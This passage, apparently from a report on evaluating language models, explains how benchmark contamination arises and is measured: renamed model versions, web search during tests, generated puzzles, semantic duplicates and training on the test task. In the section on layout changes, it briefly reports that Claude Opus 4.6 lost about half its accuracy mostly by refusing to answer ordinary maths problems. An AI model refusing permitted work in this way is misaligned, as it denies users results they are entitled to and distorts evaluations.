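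All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, but many customers use a general name that the company can redirect to a newer model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the model behind it over ten documented releases. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions in the API. A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by adding a filter or revising its standing instructions.

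The release-date rule is weaker when a company retrains a model and keeps the name, because a problem published after the original release may be older than the model that now answers it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version and recording when the test took place. Outsiders can also send the same questions at intervals and look for changes in the answers, which may reveal an update but cannot prove that the model has stayed the same.

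It is technically possible to give evaluators better proof of which model version they are testing. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later call exactly the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their study.

They also found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere explicitly prohibits some benchmarking, while the other five have broader rules against using their services to build or support competing products. An independent evaluator may therefore have to rely on the developer not to enforce these terms, as well as to be honest. One person assigned all the scores in this study, although the second author checked the evidence. The findings cover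 only public information, and a company may keep careful internal records that outsiders can't see.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access may find an item's answer online while taking the test, even if the item is newer than everything in its training data. Contest problems are especially vulnerable, since people often post solutions within hours.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The researchers mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba system that searches the web and reads pages before answering. A program flagged pages that repeated much of a question and links to sites likely to hold test material. Another language model then checked whether a page revealed the answer. On one set, it found 83% of the leaks that humans had identified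 and raised no false alarms, so the counts are probably somewhat low.

The system's searches found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, but to fewer than 1% of those from the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the system answered 97.5% of questions correctly in the largest group of questions with a revealed answer, and 84.4% when its searches found only links to likely sources of test material. Some of this gap could arise because widely copied questions are easier.

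The effect on overall scores was modest. Wang and colleagues put it at up to 4%, or about six questions in a set of only 149. But the risk varies greatly with the system. On MedQA, another medical set, Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to about 3% of the questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of a sample of 100.

Evaluators can control this problem better than any of the others. They can switch off web access, run the model in an isolated environment, or read the record of its searches and discard any question whose answer it found. Only the last option works when the test is partly meant to measure how well the model searches, but a commercial research product may not show evaluators every page it opened.

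### When the updates stop

A refreshed evaluation becomes static when nobody adds new items, but readers may not notice because it keeps its name and reputation. The newest problems in LiveCodeBench's sixth release date from April 2025, and Anthropic lists cutoffs of June 2026 for its current models. An evaluator who kept only the problems published after those cutoffs would have none left.

Researchers still use the test. *USA* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on combining separately trained models, reports results on the sixth release. It compares several training methods applied to the same older model, so any exposure to the test's items in that model's original training should affect all the methods similarly. The test can therefore still help show which method works best. It is much less suitable for comparing new models from different companies, because their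 exposure may differ widely.

Anyone can detect this failure by comparing the date of the newest item with the model's cutoff, if the reported score includes the test release or period used. Preventing it is harder, because somebody has to keep collecting, checking and marking new problems for as long as people use the test.

### Testing a system during a live contest

A test is freshest when a finished system attempts contest problems as soon as the organizers release them. The system's training ended before the problems were released, and the solutions are not yet public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes such a run by NVIDIA at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students.

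The contest had six problems worth 100 points each, over two five-hour sessions. NVIDIA's system had the same time limits as the students, the same 50 submissions per problem, and no internet access. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten varied ones, and used the partial scores to write better programs in the next round. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000 programs and chose the final ten by running them on test inputs it had generated. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful processors, so the comparison was equal in time and submissions but not in resources.

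The researchers had developed the system on the IOI 2025 problems. To make those problems a fair test, they had to remove them and any duplicates from their own training data. A no-train pledge requires the same kind of precaution and has the same weakness. The researchers had built on an existing model and used other companies' models to write worked solutions for training, and they could not remove the 2025 problems from whatever those models had already learned. The 2026 problems did not need this filtering.

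The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so readers have to take NVIDIA's word that the system was offline, that nobody helped it, and that its training had finished before the contest. They also cannot know whether NVIDIA would have published a poor result. Six problems are a small sample, but the score was probably not a fluke. In five later runs with the standard version of its method, the system averaged 521.7 points, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Only the bottom of that range is below the best human score.

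NVIDIA plans to release the model, which would let others repeat the test. The company would have needed to publish a hash of the model's weights before the contest to prove that the weights were older than the problems. Supervision by the organizers could settle the other doubts.

With open-weight models, evaluators can get similar protection without a contest. They can download a model, wait for new problems, and test it offline on their own computers. They then don't have to rely on the developer's promises about the training cutoff, data retention or later updates, though the developer may serve its customers a different version.

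The table compares the main designs. None of them prevents a developer from training on older problems that closely match the new ones.

| Design | Promise it removes | Promise it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Items newer than the stated cutoff | That the developer did not train on them | That the cutoff covers every stage of training |
| Items newer than the model's release | That the stated cutoff is correct | That the company has not updated the model under the same name |
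| Gradual replacement, as in LiveBench | That the developer did not train on questions since removed | That it did not train on questions still in use |
| Unpublished new items sent through an API | That the developer did not train the current model on them | That the company will not use them to train later models |
| New items for a model with web access | That the developer did not train on them | That the record of the model's searches is complete |
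| Downloaded weights, tested offline on later items | That the cutoff, retention terms and model name are reliable | That customers use the same version |
| Developer's own run in a live contest | That the developer kept the problems out of its training data | That the system was finished, offline and unaided, and that the company would also have published a poor result |

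## How does a program generate new test items on demand?

A refreshed evaluation has no items newer than a model on the day the model launches, but an evaluator with a program that writes problems can generate a new set that day. The evaluator then doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff, but still needs to make sure that the program's answers are correct and that the new items differ from any the developer may have generated for training.

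### The parts of a generator

A *generator* is whatever produces an evaluation's items. Some generators are language models, but the simplest are ordinary programs that fill in a template. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of GSM8K's word problems into templates. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates in full. It asks how long a cook will take to peel and sauté some food. The program picks the cook's name and the food at random from fixed lists, and does the same for four numbers:

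| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Pieces the cook peels per minute | 4, 5, 6, … 15 |
| Pieces in each batch she sautés | 20, 25, 30, … 50 |
| Minutes per batch | 5, 6, 7, … 20 |
| Total number of pieces | 60, 70, 80, … 200 |

The total must be a multiple of each of the first two numbers, so the answer is always a whole number. If Claire peels 8 onions a minute and sautés 40 in 15 minutes, 120 onions take her 120/8 + (120/40) × 15 = 60 minutes. The template includes this formula, so the program can work out the answer to every version it writes.

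A computer normally makes random choices using a calculation that starts from a number called the *seed*. Changing the seed produces a new set of items. Other researchers can generate the same items, and so repeat a test exactly, by running the same program with the same seed and settings.

Many puzzles have no simple formula for the answer, so the generator needs a solver, a program that searches for answers. After finding one answer, the solver keeps searching to check that there are no others. If it finds a second, the generator can change the puzzle, discard it or accept both answers. Most generators have a difficulty setting, such as the number of steps in a calculation or the size of a puzzle.

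### A zebra puzzle from seed to score

In a zebra puzzle, or logic-grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, what each person drinks, and so on. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built a generator for these puzzles in *ZebraLogic* and gave a small example with three houses and three attributes.

The evaluator sets the size and the seed. The generator chooses the attributes and fills in the solution at random:

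| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

It then lists all the clues of its permitted types that are true of this solution, such as "Eric lives in house 3". This gives far more clues than the puzzle needs, so the generator picks one at random and asks the solver whether the others still allow only one solution. If they do, it deletes the clue and tries another. It tries to delete simple, direct clues more often than indirect ones. In the example, six clues remain:

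1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Each attribute has 3! = 6 possible orders, so there are 6³ = 216 ways to fill in the grid before any clues are applied. Clue 4 rules out house 1 for the milk drinker, and clue 6 rules out house 2. Eric therefore lives in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Clue 1 then puts Arnold in house 2, which leaves Peter in house 1, and the remaining clues determine the drinks and hobbies. The generator cannot delete any of the six clues. Without clue 6, for example, three grids would fit.

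The model receives the puzzle and one worked example, and returns its solution in a fixed format. A program then compares the solution with the original grid. Lin and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every cell is correct, so a model that swapped gardening and photography would fail despite getting seven of the nine cells right. The zebra puzzles in LiveBench ask for only a single fact, such as one person's hobby. White and colleagues can mark the answer by checking one word, but a guess is right a third of the time in a puzzle with three people.

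A puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* possible grids, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes. Since size is not the only source of difficulty, Lin and colleagues also counted how often a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. In their tests in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 81% of the puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% overall but only 1% of those in the largest size group. As models improve, evaluators can generate larger puzzles. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) added 400 of them, including some with seven houses and five attributes. The generator can still make these harder puzzles because it starts from the solution and works backwards to the clues, while the model has to find the solution from the clues.

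The 1,000 puzzles that Lin and colleagues published are still a static evaluation, so new items require a new run of the generator.

### How much of a new test has the model already seen?

Suppose that a generator can produce *N* items, all equally likely, and that a developer trains on *n* of them chosen at random. The chance that one training item differs from a particular test item is 1 − 1/*N*. The chance that all *n* differ from it is (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*. The expected share of test items that the model has already seen is therefore

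1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*N*).

For a developer that trains on one million items, this gives:

| Items the generator can produce | Expected share of the test already seen |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% |

A test can contain a familiar item even when this share is tiny. With a billion possible items and a 1,000-item test, the evaluator should expect about one repeat, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. But a single repeat can raise the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the expected share is more useful than the chance of a repeat.

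The formula fails badly if some items are much more likely than others. For example, a generator might be able to produce a billion different items but draw half of its output from an easy level with only 10,000 possibilities. A developer that trained on a million items from this generator would almost certainly have covered every easy one, which would make up about half of any new test. Evaluators should therefore calculate the overlap separately for each task and difficulty level.

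### Why a large number of items can mean little variety

The formula also counts two items as different if they differ only in a single name. The cooking template's four lists allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, of which 2,096 meet the condition that the total is a multiple of the first two. Using 20 names and 10 foods would raise the count from 2,096 to about 419,000 questions. A hundred templates of this size would produce about 42 million.

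If a developer trained on a million of these questions, its training data would include only about 2.4% of the items in a new test, but about 99% of the combinations of numbers, since there are only about 210,000. The data would also include about 10,000 versions of every template, covering every solution method the test requires. The test would therefore have extensive task contamination despite having almost no test-set contamination.

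Larger collections of generators can have the same weakness. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes the version of GSM-Symbolic in Reasoning Gym, a library of generators, as using a fixed set of templates and otherwise varying only names and numbers.

Checks for exact duplicates may miss puzzles that differ only in their names. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) used different seeds for its training and test puzzles, then compared a fingerprint of each puzzle's clues and solution. It found no exact duplicates among the 500 test puzzles. This check would probably count a training puzzle as new if someone replaced Eric with Carl throughout. In zebra puzzles, renaming can turn any solution grid into any other of the same size, so puzzles of the same size really differ only in their pattern of clues.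 It would be more informative to count all renamed copies as one item.

### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) combined generators for 44 tasks and tested 101 models. The easy tasks are mostly arithmetic, averages and counting. The medium tasks involve finding the next number in a sequence. The hard tasks include Sudoku, logic grids and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

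The program computes the answers to arithmetic questions directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a solver lists every valid solution, and the model gets credit for any of them. The program skips puzzles that have no solution and shrinks those whose answers would not fit within the model's output limit. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving a full stack of eight disks takes 255 moves, or roughly 3,060 tokens (words and parts of words). Shrinking puzzles avoids penalizing a model for running out of space, but it could also give easier puzzles to models with lower limits.

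GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 83.6%, but it could use tools such as a calculator and code execution. The best of the open models was gpt-oss-120b:

| Tasks | GPT-5 with tools | GPT-5 without tools | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (29) | 97.3% | 88.4% | 93.3% |
| Medium (5) | 81.7% | 61.6% | 75.3% |
| Hard (10) | 71.7% | 50.3% | 59.4% |

Without tools, GPT-5 did worse than gpt-oss-120b at every level, so its lead in the main ranking probably reflects tool use more than reasoning. Web search raised scores by only about 0.3%, which fits the idea that answers to newly generated puzzles are not online. Many models also failed abruptly as puzzles grew, typically solving 80–90% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles but under 10% of standard 9×9 ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

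Srivastava and colleagues report that models with over 90% on GSM8K scored about 50% on their generated tasks, and conclude that static benchmarks overstate reasoning ability. The gap could arise without any contamination, because the generated tasks, which include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, are very different from GSM8K's grade-school word problems.

Some of the results also suggest a fault in the marking. The researchers recorded how often each model gave its answer in the required format. On the medium tasks, no model exceeded 92.00%, and most scored exactly that, from a tiny model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5. Such different models are unlikely to fail equally often through their own errors, so a problem with 8% of the items, or with the program that read the answers, probably affected every model. A solver can guarantee that the stored answer is correct, but not that the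 question is clear or that the program reads the response properly.

The paper's claims about variety also deserve caution. It reports more than 10¹⁸ versions of the Tower of Hanoi, with 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and letters as peg names. On three pegs, *n* disks have 3^*n* possible positions, or about 797,000 in total for 3 to 12 disks. Naming the pegs with three different letters multiplies this by 15,600, to about 12 billion. That is still plenty to prevent exact repeats, but most of the variety comes from relabelling the pegs. The paper's general argument is based on the number of combinations of settings and seeds, but two seeds can produce the same puzzle.

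Srivastava and colleagues used the seed 42 for their main results so that others could reproduce them. Because the seed and the code are both public, a developer can generate the same problems and train on them. Later evaluators need a new seed, preferably one that developers cannot guess.

### Familiar questions with new details

Like *AlgoBench*, *GSM-Symbolic* compares familiar questions with altered versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only names and numbers, so the method of solution stayed the same. They generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions, making 50 new 100-question tests, and tried them on 25 models. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new tests. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and argued more broadly that the models were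 matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Scores also varied between the new tests, by more than 12 percentage points for one Google model and about 15 for one of Microsoft's. Occasional random slips would be enough to explain this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically differ by about 18 points. Success may also have depended partly on the details of the questions.

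In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the questions. To a question about how many kiwis someone had picked, they added that five of them were rather small. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five. The largest drop in accuracy was over 65%. These results exposed a weakness in the models, but they are weak evidence of contamination, because the added remarks gave the models a new way to go wrong.

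A later reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), weakens the main result. The researchers retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the generated questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. There were only two models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

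With only 100 original questions, a modest effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the 12 other models may still have gained something from exposure. But the agreement among 21 of the 25 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 25 answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have easier numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions.

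The choice of versions can matter more than the choice of questions. Most evaluators pick versions at random, which measures a model's average performance. Mondorf and colleagues instead searched for the hardest versions of each question. They started from one version, changed its names and numbers one at a time, and kept the changes that pushed the model's response furthest from its correct responses to other versions. The resulting performance drops were up to five times as large as with random versions. This search helps find failures, but an evaluator who used its results to measure contamination would greatly overstate the contamination.

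#### Results on newer models

Changing names and numbers in grade-school problems now makes little difference to a good model. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in five. The pairs come from only 100 original questions, so a few awkward templates could account for the whole difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also published the questions Kutakh used in 2024, well before Haiku's training cutoff, so the model may have trained on both halves of each pair. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that it had not memorized the originals.

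*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found a much larger drop on computer code. It asked models to predict the output of 684 short programs from an existing benchmark, first with the original input and then with ten new ones. Such items are easy to generate because running the program gives the correct answer. GPT-5.2 got 99% right on the original inputs, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth on the new ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the old, so the new inputs were not too hard for every leading model. GPT-5.2 may have memorized some of the original answers, or it may be worse at handling unusual inputs, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

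*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed only the text layout of problems from a school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open models. It also fell by about half for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the model had reasoned badly or could no longer recall memorized answers. Changing the layout also protects less against memorization than changing the numbers, because the correct answer stays the same and a model that recognizes the problem can still recall it.

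### What a generator can and cannot test

A program can generate good items for any task where it can compute the right answer or reliably check a proposed one. Such tasks include arithmetic, logic puzzles, planning with fixed rules, predicting what code will do, and writing code that has to pass tests. The most useful tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, because the evaluator can keep making them harder and still mark them reliably. Random parameters can also cover cases that human authors avoid. Bean and colleagues point out that competitions without calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's success on them does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

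Evaluators have to decide whether the model may use tools, since a short program can solve many generated puzzles. Code execution alone raised GPT-5's score on the hard BeyondBench tasks from 50% to 67%. With tools, the test partly measures a different skill, writing a suitable program, which may be more relevant for a model that people use with tools.

A model's puzzle score is also limited evidence of how well it does other work. Lin and colleagues found that their ranking of models broadly agreed with rankings in mathematics and programming. As with text compression and MMLU, much of the agreement may only reflect large differences in the models' overall ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and generated puzzles are further from such tasks than most benchmarks are.

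Like LiveBench, program-generated tests largely cannot measure open-ended judgement. A template can change the names and sums in a legal dispute, but no formula determines which advice is wisest. A generator that works backwards from a solution also cannot test whether a model would discover something unknown or choose a research question worth asking, because it can only set problems whose answers it already has. Srivastava and colleagues exclude common-sense, causal and creative reasoning from BeyondBench because these often have no single answer that a program can verify. The same is true of much safety behaviour, so evaluators who want new safety scenarios on demand usually have language models write and judge them.

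## Does training on a generator's output raise scores without raising ability?

A developer that has an evaluation's generator can train a model on its output, so the model will be very familiar with the kind of question on the test even when the questions are new. Whether the model's score still reflects its ability depends on what it learned from that training.

A gain in score can have three parts. The model may have memorized particular items. It may have acquired a skill that works only on this generator's output, such as recognizing a standard layout or a small stock of clue types. Or it may have gained an ability that also helps on other tests and in real work. Researchers can estimate the parts by training a model on half of a test and then measuring three gains:

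- gain on the half used for training = memory + generator-specific skill + transferable ability
- gain on the other half = generator-specific skill + transferable ability
- gain on a control benchmark = transferable ability

A *control benchmark* tests the same ability with items from a different source. The gap between the seen and unseen halves measures memory. The gap between the unseen half and the control measures generator-specific skill, but only roughly, because ten points on one test rarely represent the same improvement as ten points on another. New items remove only the effect of memory, so generator-specific skill can still raise scores.

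### Early evidence from video games

Researchers who trained programs to play video games met this problem before language-model evaluators did. They commonly trained and tested an agent on the same levels, so they could not tell whether it had learned the game or just the levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to a coin and a program generates each level from a seed. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level every time. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent, which played about two million different levels, did best.

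A follow-up by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did equally well on new ones. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as in older game benchmarks. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on random levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

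CoinRun and Procgen test only for memorization, because their training and test levels come from the same generator. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) also tested agents on human-designed levels. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game *Frogger*, the best agents won 57% of the hard generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, a gem-collecting game, agents scored about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Memorization cannot explain the Frogs result, since the generated test levels were new too. The agents had learned to play the kind of level the generator produced, and the human-designed levels were of a different kind.

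### Searching for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran similar experiments on language models. They studied *semantic duplicates*, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but can teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test item requires a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. The researchers found training text that shares hardly any wording with this item but contains a different program for the same task.

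They first measured how common such duplicates are in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They used all the data from the later phases of training and a 1% sample from the first phase, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. An embedding model converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test item, the researchers drew candidates from the 0.1% of passages whose numbers were most similar to the item's, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs Flash had accepted.

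The search found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of 468 problems from Codeforces. The MBPP figure is solid because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, so a few misjudgements would hardly change it. The Codeforces figure depends more on the judges' accuracy. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates would accept at least one of 100 non-duplicates about 63% of the time. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, though Pro's recheck should have caught many such errors. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because Flash also missed some real duplicates and the search covered little of the early training data, which is reasonable for MBPP but less certain for Codeforces.

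Developers' usual filters remove very few of these duplicates, because most look for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with several standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All of them together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

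Some developers now also compare the meanings of training tasks and benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can find copies of published items, but a developer cannot compare its data with items that an evaluator has yet to generate.

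### Training on half of a test

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a test and measured its accuracy on both halves. They trained some versions on the items themselves and others on semantic duplicates. In each case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked reasoning for the model to imitate.

The researchers used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR. MuSR consists of generated murder mysteries in which the model has to pick the killer from two suspects. A program builds a tree of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. To make semantic duplicates, they had a model write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing details that did not affect the solution.

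The control benchmarks were True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, for MuSR; HumanEval for MBPP; and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for ZebraLogic. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test and training material | Half used for training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates with many changed details | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
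| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded copies | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

#### MuSR

When the model trained on exact copies of the mysteries, memory accounted for only 0.6 of the 21.9 points. Each half has only 125 mysteries, so the comparison could miss a memory effect of several points by chance, but most of the gain clearly extended to mysteries the model had not trained on. The control score did not rise, so nearly all of the gain looks like skill specific to the generator. An evaluator who replaced every mystery with a new one from the same generator would probably have seen almost the same inflated score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, a gain that reaches unseen items of the same test but not related tests.

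The experiment's weak point is its control benchmark, True Detective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before the training, close to the 24% it would get by guessing. A model could become considerably better at following clues and still fail these puzzles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training improved performance on new mysteries, but only weak evidence that the improvement didn't extend beyond them.

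#### MBPP

Training on exact copies of the Python exercises mostly led the model to memorize them. It gained 16.6 points on the exercises it had trained on and 2.4 on the others. Training on semantic duplicates, with reworded descriptions and alternative solutions, helped less on the exercises but raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. HumanEval is a better control than True Detective because its problems also require short Python functions and the model could already solve about half of them.

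HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise is about two standard errors and could be partly luck. It still suggests that varied practice taught the model something about programming in general, or at least about answering short programming questions.

#### ZebraLogic

Training on semantic duplicates of the zebra puzzles hardly helped. When the researchers reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and renamed the categories all at once, accuracy fell by almost nine points on both halves. They suspect that these changes, which also affected Claude's worked solutions, made the training material too different from the test.

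These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test, including many of the supposedly unseen puzzles. The training stage with those copies had raised its reported score from 28.4% to 32.9%, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control for logic puzzles because it tests science knowledge.

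#### Similar texts that are not duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data that most resembled the test items without duplicating them. This barely changed accuracy on MuSR and MBPP, and lowered it from 36.9% to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. They conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts were not much like the mysteries, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer trained on detective stories with a similar structure from a different generator.

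### A more realistic amount of contamination

A developer that contaminates its training data by accident would train on far less test material than this. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the natural rate of duplication from their MBPP search. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, or about four training examples in 10,000 for each test item.

They applied this rate to MuSR, since Olmo 3's later training data contained no duplicates of it. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions led the clean ones by the following number of percentage points:

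| Model | Mysteries with duplicates in the training data | Other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Memory accounts for about three to six points of the gain, and the remaining 10 to 11 points also appear on mysteries without duplicates. All three remaining gains are statistically significant. Olmo 3's score on the control benchmark stayed flat, while Qwen3's rose modestly.

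The rate is realistic for each item but probably not for the training data as a whole, because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, which together made up 5% of the examples. The estimate also comes from simple Python exercises, which are much more common online than stories built like MuSR's. A developer that deliberately ran a test's generator, however, could go well beyond 5%. The Olmo result also depends on the number of passes. After five, the clean and contaminated versions did about equally well on the other mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version got worse. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since their contaminated versions were already clearly ahead after five passes.

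Evaluators can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour that it has memorized answers. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a contaminated version of Llama 2. The 50 answers were nearly identical for leaked questions but varied widely for the others. Skill specific to one generator would probably leave no such trace, because the model works out the answers to new items.

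### Training on the test task

Task contamination is one form of *training on the test task*, which *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines as any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training. Other forms include adding question-and-answer exercises to the first phase of training and choosing the training data mixture by its benchmark results. Researchers discuss such methods openly. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the top 10%.

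Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention these practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers trained only a copy of each older model, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead before this training.

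An experiment with question formats strengthens the evidence on MMLU. In the standard form of ARC-Challenge, the evaluator checks which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 12.0 points when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. Switching MMLU to the format without a list reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The questions stayed the same, so memorizing them is unlikely to explain the lead. The newer models had mostly become better at choosing from a list of options, and did not necessarily know more.

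The GSM8K result is more ambiguous, because a model that practices on 600,000 problems learns mathematics as well as the style of the test. Even if the newer models led because they had learned more mathematics in their original training, the practice could have erased their lead by letting the older models catch up.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can effectively detect or prevent training on the test task. They propose to correct for it by giving all models the same practice before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. After practice, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, increasing in 274 of 276 pairs. Unequal preparation was therefore probably a major reason the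 benchmarks had disagreed.

The corrected score measures what a model could do after further training, but most customers use the model as released. The evaluator also has to fine-tune every model, which the developers of many closed models do not allow.

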